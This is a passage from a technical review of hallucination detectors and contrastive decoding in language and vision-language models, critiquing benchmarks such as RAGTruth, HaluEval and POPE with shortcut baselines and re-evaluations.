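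Within each fifth, token count was close to useless, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, partly because answers in the same fifth have similar lengths. The grouping is more informative about the other scores, since a score that only reflects length should also fail within each fifth. Two scores based on token probabilities, one of them the probability of the whole answer, kept an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 in every fifth for Mistral-7B, so they reflect something besides length. For both Llama models, the same two scores were near or below chance. A score based on the model's attention weights improved with length for Llama-2-13B, from 0.50 to 0.77, but showed no such trend for Mistral.

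Agnimo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores do not consistently depend on answer length, but they tested only one dataset and three older models. Their result doesn't contradict the high correlations that Janiak and colleagues found for Eigenscore and eRank, because a detector's scores can correlate with length for one model but not another. First-token confidence correlated only weakly with length in Gabriel and Wang's tests. A new detector therefore needs a length baseline for each model and type of question, ideally with a comparison among answers of similar length.

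## Detectors that read a model's internal states

Answer length and perplexity come from a model's output. Many researchers hope to detect hallucinations more accurately by reading the model's activations. They claim that a model's internal state differs when it hallucinates, even if the sentence it writes sounds as confident as a true one. A detector that picked up this difference would need no reference answer or extra samples, and could run while the model is writing.

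Some papers claim only that activations predict errors on a particular kind of test. Others claim to have found where a model represents truth, or which of its parts fail when it hallucinates. A high AUROC can support the first claim once researchers have ruled out simpler explanations, but the other claims need further evidence.

### Training a probe on true and false statements

The best-known probe is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). To train it, Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 short statements on six topics, about half of them true. They took most of the facts from tables and made false statements by swapping in a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

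The researchers run each statement through a language model and record the 4,096 activations of one layer at the last token. They then train a small neural network to estimate the probability that the statement is true from those activations. They train it on five topics and test it on the sixth, so it can't succeed by memorising facts about a topic such as animals. They repeat this with each topic held out in turn, and for five layers of the model.

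Azaria and Mitchell's detector had an average accuracy of 71 percent at the best layer of OPT-6.7b and 83 percent at the best layer of Llama 2 7B. As a text-only control, which many later papers lack, they trained the same network on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and accuracy was only 54 percent. Superficial differences in wording are therefore unlikely to explain the result, at least if BERT's representations capture them.

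However, people and ChatGPT wrote these statements, so the false ones aren't hallucinations by the model that read them. To get closer to the real task, the researchers had OPT-6.7b generate 245 sentences and asked three people to check them. SAPLMA labelled at most 64 percent of these correctly, or 71 percent after the researchers used some of the sentences to choose a better threshold. Its best AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.60 for BERT. SAPLMA therefore had some ability to detect the model's own mistakes, but GPT-4 labelled 84 percent of the sentences correctly just by reading them.

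Later papers use the name SAPLMA for different detectors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu replace the neural network with a logistic regression, and *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that averages activations over all tokens. Published scores for SAPLMA may therefore not be comparable.

### Scoring the use of a document

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which many researchers think stores facts from training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the theory that a model answering from retrieved documents hallucinates when it loses information from the documents and the feed-forward networks in its later layers add too much from memory.

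They turn this theory into two scores for each token of the answer.

- **External context score.** For each attention head, they take the 10 percent of document tokens that receive the most attention and average their final-layer activations. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's activations.
- **Parametric knowledge score.** For each layer, they convert the activations before and after the feed-forward network into probabilities for the next token. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a measure of how much the network changed them.

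ReDeEP averages both scores over the answer and combines them, so that a low context score and a high knowledge score count as signs of hallucination. It doesn't train a classifier on activations, but researchers have to tune its settings for each dataset.

As evidence for the theory, Sun and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B's truthful and hallucinated answers in the RAGTruth dataset. Truthful answers had the higher average context score in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. This result is almost suspiciously uniform, and the make-up of RAGTruth suggests another explanation, discussed below.

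### The text-only test in PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's *PARALLAX*, from May 2026, examines how much of the success of detectors that read internal states can be explained by the wording of the test answers. They ran 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and four methods on two of the datasets with eleven other models. According to the paper, four of the datasets supply the model with true and false answers, while RAGTruth and HaluBench contain freely generated answers. The table gives AUROC for some of the methods with Llama-3.3-70B.

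| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only score | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SAPLMA (logistic regression) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Eigenscore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

DRIFT, the researchers' own variant of the linear probe described earlier, uses the differences in activations between each pair of four layers instead of the averaged activations. Across all twelve models, DRIFT and SAPLMA, a plain supervised probe, both averaged 0.879 on HaluBench, while SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers, averaged 0.557. A version of DRIFT that skips the subtraction averaged 0.883, so the subtraction did not improve the average score on this dataset.

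The paper's broader conclusion is that the way researchers build benchmarks explains much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. Its most direct evidence is that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced the supplied answers with freely generated ones. But the new answers also needed new labels, and the paper does not describe where these came from, so the labels could account for part of the drop.

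The text-only score is harder to interpret. The paper defines it as the cosine similarity between the two answers to a question, with rare words counting for more. This gives one number per question, but calculating AUROC requires one per answer. If both answers to each question get the same number, AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The researchers might instead have compared each answer with the reference. A reference answer matches itself perfectly, so AUROC would be close to 1.0 on every dataset, including TruthfulQA, where the paper reports 0.69. Neither reading fits the published scores, and the paper gives no other rule for scoring a single answer. The code may use a sensible calculation that produces the 0.98, but the formula in the paper cannot produce it.

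A text classifier that reads one answer at a time would be a clearer control. It might well score highly on HaluEval, because ChatGPT wrote the false answers but not the true ones. *HaluEval* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes the true and false answers as highly similar, and such a classifier could test that claim.

*PARALLAX* describes HaluEval as showing the model a correct and a hallucinated answer together, but *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite that includes HaluEval, describes each prompt as containing one or the other. The two-answer prompt seems to come from *PARALLAX*'s own set-up. If so, it can't have inflated the results of researchers who supplied one answer at a time, although differences in wording still could have.

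SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, although the text alone supposedly reveals which responses are hallucinated and DRIFT scored 0.96 by reading the same model's activations. A high text-only score therefore doesn't show that a particular detector uses the wording.

Some of the low scores may also result from the test's design. TruthfulQA contributes 817 true and 817 false answers, which the paper describes as pairs. A detector such as Eigenscore samples new answers to the question and measures how much they vary. It would give both answers in a pair the same score, apart from sampling noise, so it couldn't score much above 0.5 even if it perfectly identified the questions the model tends to get wrong. This could explain its 0.50 on HaluEval, though not its 0.59 on TruthfulQA.

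### Who wrote the answers

The claim that a model's activations reveal its hallucinations is about text the model generates itself. RAGTruth contains answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, none of which is among the twelve models in *PARALLAX*. If Llama-3.3-70B was given those answers, the experiment tested whether one model's activations reveal another model's mistakes. If it generated new answers, RAGTruth's human labels don't apply to them. In either case, a low score on RAGTruth is weak evidence that a model's activations don't reveal its own errors.

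HaluBench also comes with ready-made answers and labels. According to *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025), it combines six existing datasets, including HaluEval and RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluEval as contaminated and HaluBench as a cleaner test, even though HaluBench contains HaluEval questions. This overlap may be why DRIFT reached 0.73 on HaluBench after training only on HaluEval, the best transfer between any two datasets in their paper.

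The paper's summary diagram gives a text-only AUROC of about 0.50 for freely generated answers, but the results table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. The supervised probes score 0.14 higher than that, but they were trained on labelled examples, and the text-only score, as defined, uses none. A fair comparison would train a text classifier on the same examples. DRIFT needed only about 20 labelled examples to reach its full score, so the two classes must differ in some easily learned way. The activations could differ because they reflect whether an answer is true, or because the answers are worded differently.

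The paper reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, with none significantly above chance, but its own table includes two scores outside that range. PRISM, a probe that uses an extra prompt about truth, scored 0.39. Activation variance, one of the researchers' own methods, measures how much activations differ among ten sampled answers. It scored 0.78, which is clearly above chance if the figure is right.

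Other researchers have also beaten chance on RAGTruth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B's activations for its own answers. The probes scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within each of the dataset's three tasks. SAPLMA reached 0.89 on Mistral-7B's answers to questions. These scores come from the best layer or setting. Selecting the best may have raised them somewhat, but it is very unlikely to have raised a score from chance (0.5) to 0.89.

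RAGTruth is also difficult for detectors that read only the text, though not every method fails on it. Lynx-8B, a model trained to spot hallucinations, had an average F1 of 0.87 on HaluEval and 0.60 on RAGTruth, according to *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026).

*PARALLAX* has other inconsistencies. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, a medical dataset, is 0.55 in the main table but 0.89 in the table meant to verify high scores. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT beats the text-only score by 0.04, which the paper describes as a real signal even though its own rule treats any lead below 0.05 as a possible artifact. The largest inflation the paper reports, 0.43, matches the gap on MedHallu between DRIFT and an ensemble of four methods. That gap doesn't compare results with and without the answer text.

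The paper makes a good case for adding text-only controls and shows that simple supervised probes are hard to beat on HaluBench. It cannot establish how much of the field's progress is an artifact, because its estimate depends on an undefined score and on a prompt that other researchers may not have used.

### A rule that only looks at the task

Besides wording, a detector could use the type of task as a shortcut. RAGTruth mixes question answering, news summarisation and data-to-text writing, in which a model describes a business from structured data. The data come in JSON, a format full of brackets and labels, which could make the task easy to recognise. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86 percent of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52 percent of its answers to questions and 46 percent of its summaries.

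Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. For Llama-2-7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 and 0.75 for the two versions of ReDeEP.

ReDeEP's results within each task suggest that it uses the same shortcut, though the similar totals alone don't prove it. Its AUROC was 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, all well below its overall 0.73. As with Cherif's pooled datasets, a detector can also raise its overall score by telling the tasks apart. The published figures imply a test set of 150 answers per task, with 226 hallucinated answers in total and 224 correct ones. The table uses these figures to split the overall AUROC by type of pair.

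| Pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer | Share of all pairs | Ranked correctly by ReDeEP | Ranked correctly by the task rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same task | 27% | 55% | 50% |
| From different tasks | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| All pairs | 100% | 73% | 71% |

Nearly all of ReDeEP's success comes from pairs of answers that the task rule ranks about as well as ReDeEP does. When both answers come from the same task, which is the harder and more useful comparison, ReDeEP is only slightly better than chance. For the two other models in the study, its scores within a task ranged from 0.51 to 0.67.

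Detectors that read activations can easily use this shortcut, since a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified the data-to-text task, which uses JSON input, with an AUROC of 1.0. The task may also explain why so many attention heads had higher context scores for truthful answers. Sun and colleagues pooled the three tasks in that comparison, and most of the data-to-text answers were hallucinated. If structured data lowers context scores whether or not an answer is truthful, nearly every head would show the same difference. Counting these heads separately for each task would test this.

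The same caution applies to Agnimo and colleagues' strong result for answer length on RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B. Length has an AUROC of 0.75 for that model, but the task rule has 0.81, so length may do well partly because some tasks produce longer answers.

Plain linear probes were competitive with ReDeEP. With Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression scored higher than ReDeEP on all three tasks and overall (0.80 to 0.73). With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP scored higher overall (0.75 to 0.70) but much lower on questions (0.60 to 0.88). The probes need labelled answers, but anyone with enough labelled answers to tune ReDeEP could also train a linear probe.

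### Moving a detector to new data

A detector that detects a general sign of hallucination should still work on another dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. With Llama-2-7B, all five had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55, while a logistic regression trained on SQuAD had 0.69. ReDeEP's settings also transferred badly in one direction, from RAGTruth to Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP's score on Dolly fell from 0.62 to 0.50 when the researchers used the settings they had chosen for RAGTruth.

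The paper concludes that these detectors are no better than random on unfamiliar data, which is probably too strong because of how it calculates some of the AUROCs. For the linear and sparse-autoencoder probes, the published AUROCs match those obtained from yes-or-no predictions rather than from the probes' underlying scores. An AUROC calculated this way is exactly 0.5 when a probe flags every answer, even if its scores rank the answers well.

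Probes often flag everything on new data because their threshold no longer fits. The sparse-autoencoder probe did this in six of the nine combinations of training and test task in RAGTruth, and its AUROC was 0.5 each time. Recalculating the AUROC from the probe's scores, rather than its yes-or-no predictions, might show that it transfers to some extent.

SAPLMA's figures, which do seem to be calculated from its scores, are mixed. Training on summaries and testing on data-to-text gave 0.65, but training on data-to-text and testing on questions gave 0.46. The labels also change from human ones in RAGTruth to an LLM judge's in SQuAD, so some of the loss between those datasets may come from different definitions of hallucination. Transfer is clearly poor in these tests, but they don't show that there is none.

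Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers first define the kind of hallucination they want to detect. They should then:

1. compare the detector with naive rules based on features of the dataset;
2. compare it with simple linear probes;
3. train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another;
4. check that it obeys logical rules, such as those for negation;
5. try to mark which part of an answer is wrong.

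The first two steps take little effort and would have exposed the problem with RAGTruth. The third is essential for anyone who claims to have a general detector, but less so for a narrow application. If a hospital trained a probe on its own reports and used it only on those, a failure on Wikipedia questions wouldn't matter much. The hospital would still need to check that the probe works within each type of report.

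### Adding the word "not"

The fourth recommendation comes from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, in which Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the SAPLMA probe for LLaMA 30B. They tested it on negated statements from the original dataset, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the probe's accuracy when it reads the last layer.

| Test statements | No negations in training | Some negations in training |
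|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83% | – |
| Negated scientific facts | 41% | 53% |
| Companies | 72% | – |
| Negated statements about companies | 56% | 57% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated fact the same label as the original, so it would be right only about 17 percent of the time. The probe was right 41 percent of the time, so it was responding to the negation, but not in the way a measure of truth should.

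In the last column, the training data for negated facts included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. The probe had therefore been trained on both the facts and the form of the sentence, yet it did little better than chance. At the best of the three layers the researchers tried, it reached 60 percent on negated facts and 63 percent on negated statements about companies.

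Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe had learned some property that usually accompanies truth in the training data. It might be "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". More varied training data can rule out some of these. But researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and those tend to be well known and easy to check. The errors that users most need help with are often about obscure facts, where truth and common belief are more likely to differ.

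The failure on negations seems fixable. *Truth is Universal*, written partly in response, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. The activations may therefore contain a more general signal than SAPLMA found. However, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes of this kind on transformed versions of familiar statements and concluded that the probes depend on superficial resemblance to text the model has seen.

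Role-play is a harder test for probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three language models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and people reviewed the 8,916 responses. Many of the eight published probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods, and the failures were worst when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. If only the false answers come from a conspiracy theorist, a probe can score well by detecting the character instead of the falsehood, much as a detector can score well on RAGTruth by detecting the task.

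### Word position in image captions

Models that caption images tend to invent objects late in a caption, which gives detectors an especially simple shortcut. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a baseline that scores each object by how far into the caption its name first appears, without using the image or the word itself. They compared this baseline with five detectors that read internal signals, using captions of 5,000 images.

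| Captioning model | Word position, as a share of caption length | Best of five internal detectors |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.846 | 0.834 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.742 | 0.793 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.778 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.727 | 0.802 |

Position matches the best internal detector on the three older models but scores 0.03 to 0.08 lower on the three newer ones. The internal detectors therefore improve on position for newer models, though choosing the best of five for each model slightly inflates their scores. No single detector was best on all six models. The detector with the highest average scored 0.813, against 0.805 for position.

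Chen and colleagues then tested whether the detectors depend on an object's position in the caption. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the earlier sentences and recalculated the scores. Deleting text moves the object closer to the start, but it also removes information, so in a second version they replaced the earlier sentences with text unrelated to the image. This removes the information but leaves the object roughly where it was.

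For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93 and 98 percent of the drop in score in two detectors based on attention. One adds up the attention from a word to the image, and the other adds up the attention from the word to the caption so far. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the earlier tokens, so a longer caption tends to leave less for the image. Position accounted for 67 and 20 percent of the drop in two other detectors. The fifth detector, which uses only the model's representation of the image, did not follow the pattern.

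These percentages describe how the scores respond to deleted text, so they do not show that 98 percent of a detector's accuracy comes from position. But the researchers found a prompt that made models hallucinate earlier in the caption, and with it the detectors that relied most on position did little better than chance. A detector can therefore do well on thousands of ordinary captions and fail when a user asks for something slightly different.

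### From a good prediction to a mechanism

Even a detector that passes every control may not reveal how a model hallucinates. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Harding for calling a pattern of activations a representation of truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the truth. A high AUROC with good controls is evidence only for the first condition.

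They illustrate the gap with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice. The advice contains the information, but the uncle doesn't believe the forecasts or act on them. Likewise, a probe might extract a pattern that predicts errors but doesn't affect what the model writes.

To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change the pattern and see how the model's output changes. Sun and colleagues did this for ReDeEP. They added noise to the attention heads that copy information, and separately amplified the feed-forward networks that they blame for hallucination. Each change reduced the probability of truthful answers more than the same change to other heads or networks did. This comparison is a proper control, and it shows that these components matter when the model gives a truthful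 answer.

The experiment doesn't show that the same parts fail when the model hallucinates, because disrupting heads that copy text would make almost any answer based on a document less likely. A more direct test would start with answers the model gets wrong, restore the supposedly missing signal, and count how many become faithful to the document. It would also make the same change on answers the model gets right and count how many become wrong.

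## Contrastive decoding in models that describe images

Contrastive decoding changes a model's token scores while the model writes. It is a popular way to stop models that describe images from mentioning objects that aren't there, because it needs no training and the papers that introduced it report clear gains. Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026 attribute most of those gains instead to a drift towards answering "yes" and less randomness in the choice of tokens.

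### Subtracting a noisy image

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that models invent objects when they rely on patterns learned in training instead of the picture. The researchers gave a model a picture of a black banana and gradually added visual noise. As the noise increased, the model became more likely to call the banana "yellow" or "green", the usual colours of bananas in text.

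Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model twice for each token, once on the image and once on a noisy copy. It then subtracts the second set of scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the image − α × score with the noisy copy

The scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, and α, usually 1, sets the strength of the correction. "Yellow" scores well even on the noisy copy, so the subtraction should lower its score relative to that of "black".

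The subtraction can also make a wrong answer more likely. In the earlier cell-phone example, the wrong answer, "yes", had a probability of 8.8 percent and "no" had 91.2 percent. The gap between their scores, "yes" minus "no", is the natural logarithm of 8.8/91.2, or −2.34. Suppose the noise makes objects harder to see, so that "yes" drops to 2 percent on the noisy copy and the gap there is −3.89. With α at 1, the adjusted gap is 2 × (−2.34) + 3.89, or about −0.8, and the probability of "yes" rises from 8.8 to 31 percent.

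VCD adds a plausibility constraint to keep the contrast from favoring implausible tokens. The constraint removes every token whose original probability is less than β times that of the most probable token, with β usually set to 0.1. In the example, "yes" has a probability of 8.8% and "no" has 91.2%, a ratio of 0.096, so the constraint removes "yes" and the model always answers "no".

Two related methods replace the noisy copy with a different input. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which keeps the image and adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model that it is a confused object detector. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents self-introspective decoding (SID), which keeps only the parts of the image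 that receive the least attention.

### The yes-or-no test

All three methods were tested on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a picture. Half of the questions name an object that is there. The other half name an absent object, chosen either at random, or from common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). The pictures come from three datasets, including COCO and GQA.

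On the random COCO questions, VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 83.3 to 87.7 percent. The baseline was sampling, although random variation serves no purpose in answering a yes-or-no question. Leng and colleagues also tested greedy decoding, but they put the result in their supplement, along with results for several other ways of choosing tokens.

| How the model chooses tokens | Without VCD | With VCD | Gain |
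|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at high temperature (1.5), top 50 tokens | 79.3 | 87.0 | 7.7 |
| Sampling from the top 50 tokens | 83.0 | 87.5 | 4.5 |
| Sampling from the top 90 percent of probability | 84.9 | 87.8 | 2.9 |
| Sampling at low temperature (0.7), top 50 tokens | 85.2 | 87.9 | 2.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 88.5 | 1.4 |

A higher temperature makes sampling more random. VCD's accuracy barely changes from row to row, while the baseline's varies by almost eight points, so most of the gain depends on how randomly the baseline picks its answers. Greedy decoding alone closes 3.8 of the 4.4 points between ordinary sampling and VCD, and it runs the model once per token instead of twice. The supplement correctly presents the table as evidence that VCD helps under every strategy, but it doesn't address the gain's dependence on the baseline, which is more important.

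### More "yes" answers

In a re-evaluation published at NeurIPS 2025, Yin and colleagues found an explanation for the 1.4-point gain over greedy decoding by counting how often the model says "yes". They used greedy decoding throughout this part of the study, which removes any effect of sampling.

They also built two sham methods that can't improve a model's vision. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first two, because half of the questions are about objects that are present.

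| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COCO, random** | | | | |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76% | 2% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85% | 8% |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 80% | 4% |
| Sham prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 78% | 3% |
| Sham rule for close calls | 89.6% | 44.2% | 84% | 5% |
| **GQA, adversarial** | | | | |
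| Greedy decoding | 80.9% | 54.0% | 85% | 23% |
| VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91% | 35% |
| SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 88% | 28% |
| Sham prompt | 80.5% | 55.9% | 86% | 25% |
| Sham rule for close calls | 76.4% | 65.9% | 92% | 40% |

Answering "yes" more often raises accuracy on the COCO questions, where the original model gives too few "yes" answers, but lowers it on the GQA questions, where the model already gives too many. The sham methods show the same pattern.

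The last column is stronger evidence against VCD than the comparison with the shams. Saying "yes" to an absent object is the hallucination that POPE is meant to detect, and VCD makes it about four times as common on the random COCO questions. Accuracy still rises because the model also misses fewer of the objects that are present. The original paper's results have the same problem, since its precision and recall for LLaVA-1.5 under sampling imply that the model said "yes" to 6.2 percent of absent objects without VCD and 7.8 percent with it. Helping a model notice more objects can be useful, but it isn't the same as reducing hallucination.

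InstructBLIP, another model in the original paper, is an exception. With VCD, its false "yes" answers on the random COCO questions fell from about 18 to 10 percent, while it still recognised the same share of the objects that were present. Yin and colleagues did not test InstructBLIP, so their explanation of the drift doesn't cover this result. The baseline again used sampling, so greedy decoding alone might have achieved the same reduction.

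The drift towards "yes" comes from the noisy copy. Yin and colleagues recorded the model's answers when it was given the noisy images alone. On the random COCO questions, it answered "yes" 28.2 percent of the time for noisy images and 39.2 percent for clear ones. Subtracting scores that favour "no" pushes the result towards "yes", as in the cell-phone example.

These figures also undermine the premise that noise induces hallucination. The accuracy of 76.7 percent implies that the model said "yes" to about 1.5 percent of absent objects with the noisy images, slightly fewer than with the clear ones. Most of its errors were "no" answers about objects that were there. Leng and colleagues had taken falling POPE scores on noisy images as a sign of growing hallucination, but the score also falls when a model misses objects that are present.

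Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains have nothing to do with mitigating hallucination. The sham methods alone can't prove this, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways, but they do show that higher POPE accuracy isn't evidence of better vision unless the model also gives fewer false "yes" answers.

### How much the constraint explains

The same re-evaluation argues that the plausibility constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding. In a choice between two answers, a β of 0.1 removes the weaker one only if the stronger has a probability above 10/11, or 90.9 percent. The cell-phone question, at 91.2 percent, is just above that threshold. If the stronger answer had a probability of 80 percent, both answers would remain and sampling would still pick the less likely one a fifth of the time.

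The measured effect is accordingly partial. These are accuracies for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with VCD using sampling as in the original paper.

| Questions | Sampling | Sampling with the constraint only | VCD | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| GQA, random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| GQA, popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

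The constraint alone matches VCD on the two harder GQA subsets but provides only about half of VCD's gain on the random questions, so Yin and colleagues' claim that it accounts for nearly all the gains is too strong. The constraint also closes less than a third of the gap to greedy decoding on GQA. Yin and colleagues are still right on the practical point, because plain greedy decoding beats VCD with sampling by 3 to 5 points on all three GQA subsets.

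Their results for ICD are less reliable. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, they report the same accuracy, F1 and share of "yes" answers for ICD as for the constraint alone on six subsets. Separate random samples would almost never produce 18 identical figures. Either someone copied the rows by mistake, or the contrast had no effect when the researchers ran ICD.

Huo and colleagues had tested both greedy decoding and the constraint a year earlier, when they introduced SID. In their COCO experiments, removing the constraint made VCD and ICD do worse than ordinary sampling. SID still beat sampling by 2.3 points on the random questions and 3.5 on the adversarial ones, so the constraint can't be the only source of its gain.

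Their paper also reports the best result against a greedy baseline for any of the three methods. On the adversarial COCO questions, SID scored 83.3 percent and greedy decoding 79.3. But Yin and colleagues measured greedy decoding at 83.6 percent on that subset, and SID at 82.3. The two groups probably worded the questions differently or ran the model with different settings, because they also differ in how often the model answered "yes" under greedy decoding.

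SID's published scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its accuracy and F1 under greedy decoding imply that it recognised 91 percent of the present objects in the random setting and 79 percent in the adversarial one. These percentages should be equal, because POPE changes only the absent objects between settings and greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same question. The four-point lead is weak evidence until someone explains the difference.

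### Following the correction through the layers

A correction aimed at hallucination should reduce the likelihood of a "yes" answer more when the object is absent than when it is present. In their July 2026 follow-up, Bendre and colleagues tested this inside LLaVA-v1.5-7B with 9,000 COCO questions from POPE. They used the questions the model answered "yes", about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly.

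At each layer, they fed the model's activations directly into its output layer to measure how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no", in both the original run and the corrupted one. The difference between the two measurements is the push that contrastive decoding would give the answer at that layer. They then calculated how often a wrong "yes" got a weaker push towards "yes" than a correct one did. This selectivity score is an AUROC, so 0.5 means that the correction separates wrong answers from correct ones no better than chance.

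| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity at the output layer | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average push on wrong "yes" answers | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average push on correct "yes" answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Wrong answers pushed further towards "yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |

VCD's selectivity is indistinguishable from chance (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55). The test could have detected a useful signal, because an artificial correction based on a probe's estimate of whether the object was present scored 0.88.

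ICD and SID both distinguish wrong from correct answers clearly better than chance, but Bendre and colleagues consider their signals too weak to matter. ICD's signal differs by 0.11 between wrong and correct answers, while the model typically favours "yes" by 3.16 on the same scale, so ICD could change only answers where "yes" and "no" score almost equally. The difference for SID is 1.5, but mostly because SID pushes correct answers harder towards "yes". It also pushes most wrong answers towards "yes", so it seldom corrects them.

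They also point out that whether an answer is wrong explains less than 3 percent of the variation in either method's push. This adds little to the argument, because only 7 percent of the "yes" answers are wrong. With groups that uneven, even a selectivity of 0.69 corresponds to only about 3 percent of the variation. With groups of equal size, the same selectivity would correspond to about 11 percent.

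From layer 8 onwards, probes could detect whether the object was present, but VCD's push stayed near zero until after layer 12 and peaked at layer 19. Later layers then cancelled about four fifths of it. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that this delay is weak evidence by itself, because a late correction can still be based on good information.

The most convincing control replaces the contrast with a single constant, added to the "yes" score on every question regardless of the picture.

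| Accuracy on 9,000 questions | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| With the method's contrast | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| With the method's average push on every question | 86.5% | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| With the best constant | 86.9% | 86.9% | 86.9% |

For VCD and SID, applying the average push to every picture works better than applying the push calculated for each one. The researchers picked the best constant using the test questions, but a single number can hardly overfit 9,000 questions. They did not test subtracting a constant from SID's scores. This might make the selective part of SID useful, because SID pushes everything too far towards "yes" but pushes correct answers harder. If SID with a tuned constant beat the constant alone, that would show that SID's push contains information about the picture.

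### Captions, and random noise as a control

POPE tests one-word answers, but users often want a description. CHAIR, the standard metric for captions, compares the objects mentioned in a caption with a list of the objects in the picture. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIR-I is the share of all mentioned objects that are hallucinated. Both cover only COCO's 80 kinds of object and their synonyms.

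Bendre and colleagues generated captions for 500 COCO images with LLaVA-v1.5-7B and two newer models. The table gives CHAIR-S, where lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

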